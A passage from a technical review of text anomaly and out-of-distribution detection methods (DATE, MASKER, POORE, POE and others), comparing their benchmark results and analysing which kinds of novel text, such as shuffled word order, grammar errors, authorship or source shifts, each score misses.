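The text messages come from a spam collection, but the anomalies are ordinary messages with gibberish added. All the reviews are of one restaurant, and only positive ones count as normal. None of the datasets tests for text from a different source or on a different topic, so good results on them wouldn't show that a detector can recognise a court report as out-of-distribution.

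Cao and colleagues' own method, TokenCore, stores BERT's vectors for all words in the normal training texts. It scores each word in a new document by the distance from its vector to the nearest stored one, then averages these scores to get the document's score. Two later methods use the same datasets. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores for each word. The first measures how unusual the word's spelling and immediate surroundings are, and the second measures how badly a network trained on normal text rebuilds the word's BERT vector. *SIM* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits each BERT vector into parts and trains a network to distinguish normal vectors from slightly shifted ones.

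| Word level, AUROC / AUPRC | Text messages | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | 67.9 / 1.4 | 82.7 / 5.3 | 63.7 / 4.1 |
| DiFA | 99.2 / 45.8 | 89.1 / 46.8 | 87.4 / 11.6 |
| SIM | 98.4 / 28.7 | 74.8 / 17.8 | 72.1 / 5.2 |

The AUPRC is much lower than the AUROC because abnormal words are rare. If they make up 1% of all words, a threshold that wrongly marks only 2% of the normal words still produces about two false marks for every abnormal word. DiFA's marks would therefore be much less reliable for an editor than an AUROC of 99.2 suggests.

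Combining the two scores doesn't always help DiFA either. On the grammar dataset, the spelling-and-surroundings score alone reached an AUROC of 94.4, seven points above the combination. Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-nano, which detected gibberish well but did worse than chance on the other two datasets. It is a small model from 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current language models.

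Qian and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of aggregation rules, because they applied several to the same word scores:

| Document level, AUROC | Text messages | Reviews | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 83.0 |
| Maximum | 89.5 | 97.1 | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Top-k | 87.1 | 97.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| DiFA's learned rule | 90.7 | 97.8 | 73.1 | 87.2 |

The learned rule is a small network that sets the weights of the maximum, top-k and two other summaries for each document. Its average AUROC is almost the same as top-k's, but its average AUPRC is higher, at 59.7 compared with 54.2. The maximum scores almost ten points higher than the mean on gibberish, which usually affects one or two words, and five points lower on grammar.

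The grammar result is weak evidence because the test had 30 abnormal documents and about 135 normal ones, which gives an AUROC near 70 a standard error of almost six points. It is still some evidence against always using the maximum. Yan and colleagues use the maximum in SIM because abnormal words often make up less than 1% of the total and a mean would dilute their scores. That argument is sound for a single burst of gibberish, but they didn't test the mean on SIM's own word scores. When the kind of anomaly to expect is unknown, top-k is the safest of the simple rules.

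None of the three papers tests DATE or any other pretext score on these datasets. DATE produces a score for every token, although Yan and colleagues write that methods such as DATE score only entire texts and can't locate abnormal words. To test it on these datasets, someone would only have to combine the scores of each word's tokens, for example by keeping the highest, and then apply the same document rules.

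The new methods build on pretext tasks, but none of them scores a new text by how well a model restores or checks its words. Their BERT vectors come from a model trained to restore hidden words. Like DATE, SIM trains on artificial anomalies, but it makes them by moving vectors, so they don't correspond to actual words. DiFA alters both spellings and vectors, and uses the results to learn how to combine its scores.

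Artificial anomalies could give a detector an advantage when they resemble the test anomalies, as altered spellings resemble gibberish. This advantage explains little of DiFA's AUROC on text messages, because the score based on rebuilding vectors, which requires training only on normal text, already reached 98.6. It may explain more of the AUPRC, which rose from 26.0 to 45.8 when DiFA combined the two scores.

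## Using masking when the familiar text has class labels

The sports detector has no class labels, but many programs already sort text into classes. A bank's chat assistant, for example, assigns each message to an intent, which is what the customer wants done, such as paying a bill. It also has to reject out-of-scope requests, which fit none of its intents. CLINC150, a common test collection, has 150 intents and about 1,000 out-of-scope test requests.

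Such a program can compute an anomaly score from its own classifier, usually in one of two ways:

- Top softmax probability: 1 − max_c p_c(x)
- Mahalanobis distance: min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

Softmax, the classifier's last step, turns its outputs into probabilities p_c that add up to 1 over the known classes. In the other formula, v is the classifier's internal vector for the text and μ_c is the average vector of class c. The matrix Σ describes how much familiar vectors vary around their class averages, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they hardly vary. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared the two scores using RoBERTa in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 97.1 with the top probability and 98.4 with the distance.

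### Confidence from a few words

A softmax classifier has no option for "none of these", so a single word can make it confident. Suppose 150 intents are equally common, and "rental" appears in 90% of car-rental requests and 0.1% of the requests for each other intent. A classifier that used only this word would give car rental a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 149 × 0.001), or 86%. If the rest of the request is about skis, which no training request mentions, the probability may hardly change.

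Cho, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, found this error in their own detector, which accepted a question about cheap rental skis as a car-rental request. It also mistook "What oil is best for chicken" for a question about changing a car's oil. The detector scores a request by its similarity to the nearest training example, so the problem isn't limited to softmax scores.

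Relying on keywords also causes false alarms. The word "text" appears in 96 of the 100 training sentences for the intent of sending a text message, and the detector rejected "Tell fred that i don't have his guitar", which has the same intent but doesn't contain "text".

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran and colleagues (2023) made nonsense headlines by shuffling together all the words from a news category, such as politics. The classifier was almost as confident about these as about real headlines in the same categories, so using its top probability to separate the two gave an AUROC of only 59.0.

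Shared keywords don't explain every error. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) took pairs of easily confused banking intents and masked the five words each pair shared most often. The classifier still confused most of the pairs. It assigned "my water", followed by a mask symbol, to the bill-balance intent with 84% confidence. But "water" may still suggest a bill, and the classifier had not learned to handle masked requests, so the result doesn't show that it understood the context.

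### MASKER: restoring keywords and doubting them

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, use masking to make a classifier rely less on keywords. In their example, a classifier for news about the company Apple should reject "I ate an apple this morning" but accept a sentence about Tim Cook that never names the company. Training works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and record its attention to each word, meaning the weight the word gets when the model forms its vector for the whole text.
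2. Add up each word's attention over the training texts and keep the highest-scoring words as keywords, ten times as many as there are classes.
3. Mask each keyword in a text with probability 0.5 and train the model to restore it from the remaining words.
4. In another copy of the text, keep the keywords but mask each of the other words with probability 0.9. Train the classifier to give every class the same probability on this copy.

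The loss for the fourth step, with C classes, is

L(unsure) = Σ_c (1/C) ln((1/C) / p_c)

It is zero if all the probabilities are equal. With four classes, it is about 2.1 if the classifier gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. The total loss is

L = L(class) + 0.001 × L(keywords) + 0.001 × L(unsure)

where L(class) is the usual classification loss on the full text.

Moon and colleagues tested each part on Amazon reviews from 50 product categories, with a quarter of the categories familiar and the rest novel. They also replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all the outputs can be low at once.

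| Version of BERT | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 78.5 |
| Yes-or-no outputs | 80.6 |
| Yes-or-no outputs, restoring random words | 80.5 |
| Yes-or-no outputs, restoring keywords | 83.3 |
| Yes-or-no outputs, unsure when context is masked | 82.6 |
| Yes-or-no outputs, both masking tasks | 85.5 |

These results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 points or less, so they are stronger evidence than DATE's ablation. Restoring random words didn't help, which suggests the gain comes from the choice of keywords and not from extra training on masked-token prediction. Accuracy on familiar reviews stayed at about 85%.

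The paper's most prominent result is a rise from 87.0 to 98.6, with newsgroup posts as familiar text and film-review sentences as novel text. This was the largest gain for BERT among ten pairs of datasets. The average gain was 4.8 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. All ten pairs test far novelty. Moon and colleagues used only the classifier's top output as the score, so their results don't show whether MASKER also improves the Mahalanobis distance.

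### POORE: pushing masked texts away

Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022), in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, tested that combination along with their own method, POORE. Like MASKER, POORE keeps the keywords and masks other words at random, but it treats the masked text as an artificial novel text and trains the model to move the masked text's vector away from the original's.

POORE starts from a classifier that has already finished training. It chooses keywords by attention too, but gives more weight to words from training texts that lie far from their class averages. It then trains for one more pass through the data with the loss

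L = L(class) + a × L(keywords) − b × (average distance between f(x) and f(x̃))

Here f(x) is the vector of the original text, f(x̃) is the vector of its masked copy, and a and b are weights. The keyword loss again comes from restoring masked words. Because of the minus sign, a larger distance lowers the loss. The paper calls p the masking probability, but its printed rule masks a word with probability 1 − p, so anyone rebuilding POORE should check the masking rate.

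The tests used three collections of requests and dialogues. In STAR, the novel items are turns marked as ambiguous or out-of-scope. In FLOW, they come from users who stray far from the topic, and in ROSTD, they are requests written to be beyond an assistant's abilities.

| AUROC | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, top probability | 68.3 | 61.1 | 91.5 |
| MASKER, top probability | 71.5 | 68.2 | 87.0 |
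| Ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 73.1 | 99.5 |
| MASKER, Mahalanobis | 79.4 | 73.0 | 99.4 |
| POORE, Mahalanobis | 81.1 | 74.1 | 99.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the score, which requires no retraining. On STAR, switching to the Mahalanobis distance adds 8.6 points and POORE adds another 4.2. On FLOW, the switch adds 12.0 points and POORE only 1.0, while the false-positive rate at 90% recall worsens from 63.8% to 69.3%. POORE's new way of choosing keywords contributes little, since POORE still scores 80.7 on STAR and 73.4 on FLOW with MASKER's keywords.

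MASKER lowered the top-probability result on ROSTD by 4.5 points, so its gains don't carry over to every dataset. In this comparison, it too had only one extra pass through the data, which may not have been enough.

POORE's weight b is also hard to set. Sundararaman and colleagues searched for the best value on each dataset and chose 1 for STAR, 0.01 for FLOW and 0.00001 for ROSTD. Someone without novel examples would have little basis for choosing among values that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

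### Masking the keywords instead

*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse. Its method, POE, masks the words with the highest attention one at a time until the text's Mahalanobis distance from the familiar classes is greater than that of any real training text. During training, POE fills the gaps with random words and treats the resulting texts as an extra class. It uses a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

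We can compare POE with the same contrastive training without the artificial texts to see what they add. The table gives the results for RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance.

| Familiar and novel text | Ordinary training | Contrastive training | POE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Yelp reviews | 64.6 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| Five news categories, other categories | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.7 |

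The 28-point gain on Yelp reviews comes mostly from the contrastive loss, and it didn't carry over to BERT, where POE scored only 73.0. POE also made this gain by rejecting texts that a film-review classifier can handle, as Arora and colleagues found. On unseen categories and intents, which the bank's assistant needs to reject, POE improved on ordinary training by two points or less.

None of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested scored above 62.4 on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. These low scores are poor evidence against using artificial novel texts, because a positive review rewritten as a negative one still belongs to a known class, and the classifier has good reason to be confident about it.

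### What artificial texts leave out

Masking can only produce variations on familiar text. From "where can I find a cheap rental car nearby", MASKER and POORE might keep little more than "rental car", while POE might keep "where can I find a cheap" and add random words after it. None of them would produce a request for rental skis, because "skis" isn't in the original and random filling is very unlikely to put it in the right place. The model therefore has to generalise from damaged requests to sensible ones on other subjects, and the training doesn't guarantee that it will.

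Texts from other datasets bring in new subjects, but they can be too easy to recognise as novel. In *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with an extra "novel" class and compared several sources of examples for it. They used banking requests, treated a quarter of the intents as familiar, and measured detection by F1, which combines precision and recall. Training on texts from other datasets gave an F1 of 14.9 for novel requests, compared with 87.1 for training on banking requests with some phrases replaced.

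Zhang and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on five examples per intent. It rejected 97.0% of off-topic requests but only 78.4% of unsupported banking requests. The difference matters because a bank's customers mostly ask about banking.

Artificial texts close to the familiar ones may not be novel. Lang and colleagues had people check 1,000 requests made by phrase replacement and found that up to 39% still expressed a known intent. Masking carries the same risk. If POORE reduces "please transfer money to my savings account" to "transfer money", it trains the model to move away from a request that a customer could type.

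As a remedy, Lang and colleagues give each artificial text a soft label, which splits the probability between "novel" and the classes of its neighbours. This raised the F1 for phrase replacement from 87.1 to 89.8. POORE does not include this safeguard.

Later work has mostly combined sources. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) and *DROID* (2025) both train on artificial outliers together with text from open-domain datasets. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) adds a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, that checks a request against three candidate intents. The paper creates each out-of-scope training example by pairing a real request with three wrong intents, so the text stays natural and only the correct answer changes. However,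 the request still comes from a known intent, so this doesn't add new subjects either.

The most direct remedy is to train on real out-of-scope requests. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), which introduced CLINC150, reports that models tended to improve when trained on more of these requests, but that the requests are expensive to collect. Once the assistant is running, the bank could gather some from conversations that went wrong.

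### When to use the class labels

A classifier-based score is the better choice if reliable labels exist and the aim is to reject text that fits none of the classes. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the classifier's top probability detected unseen news categories with an AUROC of 78.9, compared with 60.2 for perplexity. Perplexity usually did better when only the style or source changed.

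The bank should start with the Mahalanobis distance, which it can compute from its existing classifier, and compare it with the top probability on held-back intents. If the errors often involve familiar keywords, the bank could also try POORE, which takes only one extra pass, but the gains are modest, so it should test POORE before adopting it.

A one-class pretext score such as DATE's suits collections that have no labels, or whose labels have little to do with what the owner wants to reject. A classifier trained on a sports archive labelled as football, tennis and sailing would learn to tell those sports apart rather than to tell sport from law. It could confidently assign a report on a footballer's trial to football. DATE at least trains on how sports stories use all their words, but neither the MASKER nor the POORE paper compares its method with DATE, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

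## Which kinds of novel text the scores miss

DATE's average AUROC of 90.0 on AG News measures how well it detects one kind of novelty, a change of topic. A court report contains many words that are rare in sports news, so the discriminator has many chances to find one that doesn't fit. A text can also be novel in its word order, grammar, author or source. Most of its words may then be as likely as they are in familiar text, in which case a score based on single words has little to detect.

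### Words in the wrong order

Mai and colleagues tested the same models separately on texts from classes left out of training and on familiar texts with the words shuffled. For example, shuffling turned "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns" into "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining". The texts came from six collections: 20 Newsgroups, Reuters, AG News, film reviews from IMDb, tweets with a true or false rating from the fact-checking site Snopes, and spam and ordinary emails from the energy company Enron.

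One study fine-tuned BERT with masked-token prediction, left-to-right prediction and the contrastive loss that had worked best on contaminated training data, and used each of the three losses as an anomaly score. On average, fine-tuning gave an AUROC 11.6% higher than other methods for changes of class and 22.8% higher for shuffled texts.

The larger gain on shuffled texts makes sense given how the other methods work. One averages a text's word vectors. An average doesn't depend on word order, so a shuffled text gets the same score as the original and the AUROC has to be 50. DATE accounts for order, but its score saturates for any reasonably likely word, so it hardly changes when shuffling lowers a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.001. DATE's AG News model also trains on texts in which half the words are random, so it has little opportunity to learn which words follow one another.

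Mai and colleagues then made the task harder by moving blocks of two, three or four words instead of single words, which leaves more of the original order intact. From single words to blocks of four, the AUROC fell by 4% with left-to-right prediction and by 11% with masked-token prediction. The AUROC of BERT without fine-tuning, which also scored texts by masked-token prediction, fell by about 11% too, so the difference probably comes from the scoring method.

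Rearranging a 20-word text in blocks of four words creates four breaks where the wrong words meet, with eight words next to them. A random mask over three words misses all eight about 19% of the time. Left-to-right prediction scores every word, so it always includes the first word after each break.

Fine-tuning didn't improve the contrastive loss's results on this test, perhaps because two encodings of a shuffled text can still match each other. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss treating the sentence as a whole.

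They also checked how easily a simple classifier could separate the models' vectors for familiar and novel texts. Models whose vectors were easier to separate tended to be better at detecting new classes, but not at detecting shuffled texts. A model that is good at detecting court reports may therefore be poor at detecting scrambled sports reports.

These tests may understate how well left-to-right prediction works on ordinary prose. Mai and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words before training, so even the familiar texts had lost much of their grammar. In a complete sentence, a misplaced "the" or "of" would be further evidence that the text is unfamiliar.

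### Grammar and figures of speech

In *AD-NLP*, Bejan, Manolache and Popescu (2023) compared DATE with three earlier methods on seven datasets covering changes of subject, style and grammar, and the presence of metaphors. In the five datasets with several classes, they treated each class in turn as familiar and all the others as novel. They searched for the best settings for the earlier methods but gave DATE fixed settings, using those from AG News for every dataset except 20 Newsgroups.

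| Dataset | Average words per text | DATE | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 31 | 90.0 | 84.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups subjects | 92 | 83.2 | 71.3 |
| Book categories | 618 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Song genres | 249 | 58.0 | 52.3 |
| Acceptable sentences, unacceptable as novel | 8 | 57.2 | 53.3 |
| Book authors | 619 | 55.2 | 78.4 |
| Sentences without metaphors, metaphors as novel | 15 | 51.1 | 76.6 |

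DATE did best on the three datasets that test a change of subject. Its low average for authors is doubtful because the individual results appear to contain errors, but those errors don't explain its other low figures.

The unacceptable sentences come from linguistics publications, and many are wrong in only one respect. In "They caused him to become angry by making him", almost every word fits its neighbours, so a score that averages over words hardly changes. DATE also started from random weights and had to learn English grammar from a few thousand sentences of about eight words each. Its mask patterns are ill-suited to such short texts because, over eight positions, about five of the 1,225 possible pairs of patterns would be identical, and the discriminator couldn't distinguish them.

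Pretrained models do know a good deal about grammar. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one word and checked whether a model gave the correct word a higher probability than the wrong one. The results for RoBERTa depended on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Example of the wrong word | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
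| Wrong form of a word | Casseroles that "disgusts" someone | 96–100% |
| Subject or object that doesn't suit the verb | A hamster that "entertained" a backpack | 75–100% |
| Implausible event | A hamster that "lifted" a backpack | 45–94% |

The ranges cover three to five test sets per row, some with only about 30 pairs. Li also tried a score that measures how unusual a word's internal vector is. With RoBERTa, this score ranked 97% to 100% of the pairs correctly for wrong forms. On two of the sets of implausible events, it ranked only 49% and 58% correctly, while masked-token prediction reached 94% and 88%. The choice of score can therefore determine which anomalies a detector finds, even with the same pretrained model.

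Ranking such pairs is much easier than detecting errors in a stream of unrelated sentences. Suppose an error raises the surprisal of one word in a 20-word sentence by 8. The sentence's average rises by 0.4, so the faulty version always scores higher than the correct one. But the averages of unrelated sentences also vary with subject and vocabulary. If these averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is only about 61. Averaging can therefore hide an error that sharply raises one word's surprisal, and keeping the separate word scores would help more than training a better model.

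Common metaphors give even less evidence of novelty. Bejan and colleagues label a whole sentence as metaphorical if it contains any metaphor, and their example mentions "the collapse of Keyser Ullman". Newspapers often write about firms collapsing, so the phrase should not be improbable to a language model. DATE's score of 51.1 is what we should expect if it measures only how familiar the words are.

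All three earlier methods scored above 75, which is more surprising because two of them use only average word vectors. They may have detected genre instead of metaphor. The sentences come from academic writing, news, fiction and conversation, and if conversation contains fewer metaphors, a detector can score well by separating it from the other genres. A test within a single genre would show whether this happened.

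### Style and authorship

Song lyrics are a difficult test of style because genre depends heavily on melody and rhythm, which the text doesn't include. The labels are also crude because, for much of the collection, Bejan and colleagues gave every song the most common genre Spotify lists for its artist. A folk song by a rock singer is therefore labeled rock. DATE scored between 51.2 for metal and 70.2 for jazz.

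*Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* reports an earlier run, also on ten genres, with a similar average of 61.3. But in that run DATE missed useful information in the lyrics when hip-hop was the familiar genre, scoring 60.2 while CVDD scored 84.3. One of CVDD's learned themes consisted of colloquial verb forms such as "turnin" and "walkin", and another of Spanish words. A detector that looks for themes may therefore recognise a genre by a few characteristic words, even if most of the lyrics could belong to any genre.

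The thesis also tested speeches from the European Parliament, with native English as the familiar text. The AUROC was 55.4 for translations into English and 56.0 for English by non-native speakers. All the speeches come from the same parliament, so differences in subject give the detector little help. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the collection has 116,341 native sentences.

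DATE's authorship results in *AD-NLP* vary far more. The benchmark uses passages from several books by each author, with 400 to 500 for training and 100 for testing. It counts the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as one of the authors.

| Familiar author | DATE | One-class SVM | CVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 100 | 94.7 | 83.0 |
| Charles Darwin | 99.8 | 75.4 | 82.9 |
| Mark Twain | 93.7 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
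| L. M. Montgomery | 61.5 | 84.9 | 94.1 |
| Agatha Christie | 55.2 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Edgar Allan Poe | 48.7 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| Charles Dickens | 35.1 | 85.1 | 90.0 |
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 34.7 | 41.8 | 55.4 |
| H. G. Wells | 11.8 | 59.8 | 37.9 |
| Walter Scott | 11.0 | 82.1 | 91.0 |

Government documents and natural history are easy to tell from novels by their subject, so the scores for the CIA and Darwin are poor evidence of whether a method detects style. An AUROC as low as 11.0 would mean that DATE rated Scott's own passages as more novel than other authors' passages in 89% of comparisons.

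This reversal is probably a printing error. For Scott, Wells, Dickens, Poe and Christie, the printed AUROC equals the paper's AUPRC for finding familiar passages. Scott's AUPRC for finding novel passages is 94.6, but with 100 familiar and 900 novel passages, it could be at most about 82 if the AUROC were 11. In the book-category test, which has the same numbers of texts, historical books had similar AUPRCs to Scott and an AUROC of 66.7. DATE's true AUROCs for Scott and Wells are therefore probably closer to 60 than to 11.

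The result for Doyle is more credible. The AUPRC for familiar passages is 7.2, below the 10 expected from guessing, which fits a reversed ranking. The one-class SVM also scored below 50 on Doyle, so the passages may be part of the cause, not only DATE.

Differences in vocabulary could explain this result. If Doyle's passages contain more rare words than the other authors' passages, and those words seldom recur in his training passages, his text will look more novel. Darwin's technical terms would cause less trouble because he repeats them. Rare words also raised the surprisal that Li measured in the lower layers of language models. Comparing word frequencies in the benchmark's passages would test this explanation, but Bejan and colleagues leave linguistic analysis of the authors to later work.

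Too little training text is a weaker explanation. The authorship experiment in *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* used fan fiction by 19 authors, ten of whom took a turn as the familiar author. It also used DATE's AG News settings, and varied the number of training articles:

| Training articles by the familiar author | Lowest AUROC | Average | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1 | 77.4 | 95.4 |
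| 5 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 97.4 |
| 15 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 100 |
| 25 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 100 |

Even with a single article, the ranking was never reversed. A shortage of text may bring the AUROC close to 50, but these results don't suggest that it pushes it well below that. Shortening the passages would have a similar effect, because it discards evidence about the author without giving other authors an advantage. DATE's AG News settings allow 128 tokens, so it could process at most about a fifth of an average book passage.

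The fan-fiction results don't establish that DATE can recognise style in general. With 25 training articles, only five by the same author remained for testing, so one misplaced article could change the result considerably. The fan-fiction writers may also have written about different fictional worlds. In the printed examples, one describes wizards and monsters and another describes the court of Henry VIII, so DATE could separate those two by subject alone.

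Style may still have contributed, because the experiment only lowercased the text, leaving punctuation and common words intact. The trained model marked some of the other author's punctuation as suspicious, but it also marked common words in a text by the familiar author, so these marks aren't reliable evidence of authorship. A better test would have all the authors write about the same characters and events.

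### Changes of source and changes of content

A detector may also respond to the wrong kind of novelty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier with perplexity from a GPT-2 model of similar size on 14 pairs of familiar and novel datasets. Twelve pairs mainly involve a background shift, such as film reviews paired with business reviews. The other two involve a semantic shift, where the novel texts belong to unseen categories.

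| Average AUROC | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 background shifts | 87.9 | 67.4 |
| 2 semantic shifts | 67.8 | 83.9 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. Two pairs are few, but Arora and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. For a text x with label y, let s be the semantic features and b the background features. If the two are independent, the classifier's probability for a label is

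p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) × p(b) × p(y)

The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. An ideal classifier therefore ignores background features, however unusual they are. An ideal language model includes both kinds:

ln p(x) = ln p(s) + ln p(b)

If most of a text's features are background features, normal variation in them can hide a change in the few semantic features. For example, a match report in an unusual style may have a higher perplexity than a court report in the agency's usual style.

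Controlled experiments also fit this explanation. Arora and colleagues added Wikipedia text to one set of film-review sentences and added online comments to another, then treated the first set as familiar and the second as novel. Perplexity separated the sets better as the added texts got longer. When they moved more news categories from the familiar side to the novel side, the classifier's confidence got better at distinguishing novel text from familiar text.

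Real classifiers are not ideal, however. A larger RoBERTa model was much better at separating film reviews from reviews of businesses, perhaps because it had learned some of the background features, but its result on unseen news categories barely changed.

The news categories also overlap considerably. A simple word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel news reached an AUROC of only 72.0, compared with 96.7 to 100 on the 12 background shifts. Vocabulary usually differed clearly between sources, but often not between news categories. Perplexity therefore scored 60.2 on the news categories partly because they are hard to tell apart and partly because it was a poor choice of score.

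DATE's ideal output rises with a word's probability, so it should respond to both kinds of shift, much as perplexity does, but Arora and colleagues did not test it. If the owner of the sports detector wants to accept fans' posts but reject court reports, a pretext score alone can't make that distinction. Adding fans' posts to the familiar text would help but would also make that text more varied.

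### Repetition and reversed rankings

Perplexity can rank novel text as more familiar than the training data if the novel text repeats itself. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2 on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. They then tested it on several sets of altered or artificial pairs:

| Novel pairs | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, classifier confidence |
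|---|---|---|
| A word replaced by its opposite | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| The phrase "and true is true" added five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Questions of numerical reasoning | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| The same phrase added once | 42.4 | 61.7 |

In the pairs with opposites, the second sentence repeats nearly all of the first. The sentences in the numerical pairs also share many words. GPT-2 can predict the repeated words easily because it has just processed them.

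Repeating a phrase can sharply lower a text's perplexity, even when the phrase is nonsense. Suppose a 30-token pair has an average surprisal of 4, or 120 in total. Adding "and true is true" five times makes it 20 tokens longer. If the first copy adds 24 to the total surprisal and the other four together add only 1.6, the average over all 50 tokens falls to 2.9, and perplexity falls from 55 to 18.

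Masked-token prediction probably has the same weakness. When one copy of a phrase is hidden and another stays visible, the model can restore the hidden words by copying, just as it can restore part of a split word from the other pieces. DATE may be less vulnerable because its score saturates, so repetition barely changes the score of a word that was already fairly likely. But familiar words can still outweigh a few implausible ones in DATE's average, and Arora and colleagues don't measure this effect.

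These reversals happen because the altered pairs are unusually predictable, whereas the suggested cause for Doyle is that his own passages are unusually hard to predict. In both cases, the score measures predictability correctly, but predictability is a poor guide to where the text came from. A simple check for repeated phrases would detect some of the altered pairs but wouldn't correct the ranking of Doyle's passages.

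### When the familiar text is varied

When the familiar text is varied, fewer words count as implausible, so novel text is harder to detect. In one of DATE's tests on 20 Newsgroups, the only familiar class was "miscellaneous", which appears to consist of for-sale posts, and DATE scored 86.0. Xiao and Fan ran nearly the reverse test, with the for-sale group as novel and the other 19 groups as familiar, and DATE scored 51.5, little better than guessing.

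Detecting advertisements after training on the other 19 groups is harder than the reverse. A detector trained only on advertisements can pick out posts about religion, medicine or space travel by their vocabulary. But the other 19 groups include discussions of computers, cars and motorcycles, which people also sell, so an advertisement for a disk drive contains mostly familiar words and is novel mainly in its purpose.

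DATE's formula shows that varied training text can quickly weaken the signal, because a word common in only one group can look normal almost everywhere. Suppose "drive" has a probability of 0.01 in a computing group and almost zero in the other 18 groups. If the groups are equally common and the context gives no help, its overall probability is 0.01/19, or about 0.0005. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the ideal discriminator would still give the word a 94% chance of being original. A discriminator trained on a single group where the word has a probability of one in a million would give it a 3% chance.

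A better model could use the context to work out which group a post resembles, then detect words that don't belong in that group. This may be hard for DATE's small discriminator to learn, especially from texts with many random replacements. The comparison by Mai and colleagues is consistent with this, because their fine-tuned BERT models had a particularly large advantage over DATE when the familiar text covered several classes.

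Three earlier methods also did worse when the for-sale group was the novel class. The first column below comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, which reports the best configuration of each earlier method. The second comes from Xiao and Fan, who used GloVe word vectors for the earlier methods.

| AUROC | For-sale posts familiar | For-sale posts novel |
|---|---|---|
| DATE | 86.0 | 51.5 |
| CVDD | 75.7 | 62.6 |
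| Isolation forest | 62.4 | 56.1 |
| One-class SVM | 62.1 | 55.9 |

The best method Xiao and Fan tested reached only 74.6 with the for-sale posts as novel, so the boundary is hard in this direction for many kinds of detector. But DATE's score dropped 34.5 points, and it fell from first to last among the four methods in the table.

Two older language models, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and Mistral with seven billion, did even worse than DATE on a sample of these posts. Xiao and Fan showed them 100 familiar posts and asked for anomaly scores, without further training. Llama 3 scored 44.1 and Mistral 31.3, so both again tended to rate the novel posts as more normal than the familiar ones. This may be because a plain advertisement looks more normal than an angry argument from one of the discussion groups.

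Several differences of setup could account for part of DATE's drop:

- **Amount of training text.** The smallest of the six subjects has 577 training posts, while the 19 familiar groups have 10,419. A larger and more varied collection may need a larger model or longer training.
- **Preparation of the text.** The DATE experiments removed numbers and much else from the posts. Prices and contact details could help to identify an advertisement, so any difference in this step could affect the result.
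- **Settings.** Manolache and colleagues chose their mask settings for tests with one broad subject as familiar text, and these may not suit 19 groups at once.
- **Repeated runs.** Xiao and Fan report averages over five runs, while the figure of 86.0 has no published measure of variation between runs.

The share of novel posts also differs, but it doesn't systematically affect the AUROC. Differences in setup can matter a great deal on this dataset. With "miscellaneous" as the familiar class, CVDD scored 75.7 in the DATE experiments and 59.6 in *AD-NLP*, although Manolache worked on both.

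A general fault in Xiao and Fan's version of DATE is less likely, because that version averaged 81.0 on five tests in which a single category of Wikipedia entries was familiar. However, it scored only 56.4 with psychology abstracts as the familiar text and abstracts from other sciences as novel, so a single familiar class doesn't guarantee a good result. Psychology overlaps with medicine and biochemistry, and all scientific abstracts share a lot of vocabulary.

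Variety is therefore a plausible cause of the drop, but the two figures can't measure its effect. A direct test would keep the for-sale posts as the novel class and train DATE on one familiar group, then five, then 19, with the same number of training posts, preparation and settings each time. A similar test of the sports detector would start with football alone and gradually add other sports, to see whether court reports become harder to detect.

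### What to expect from each kind of novelty

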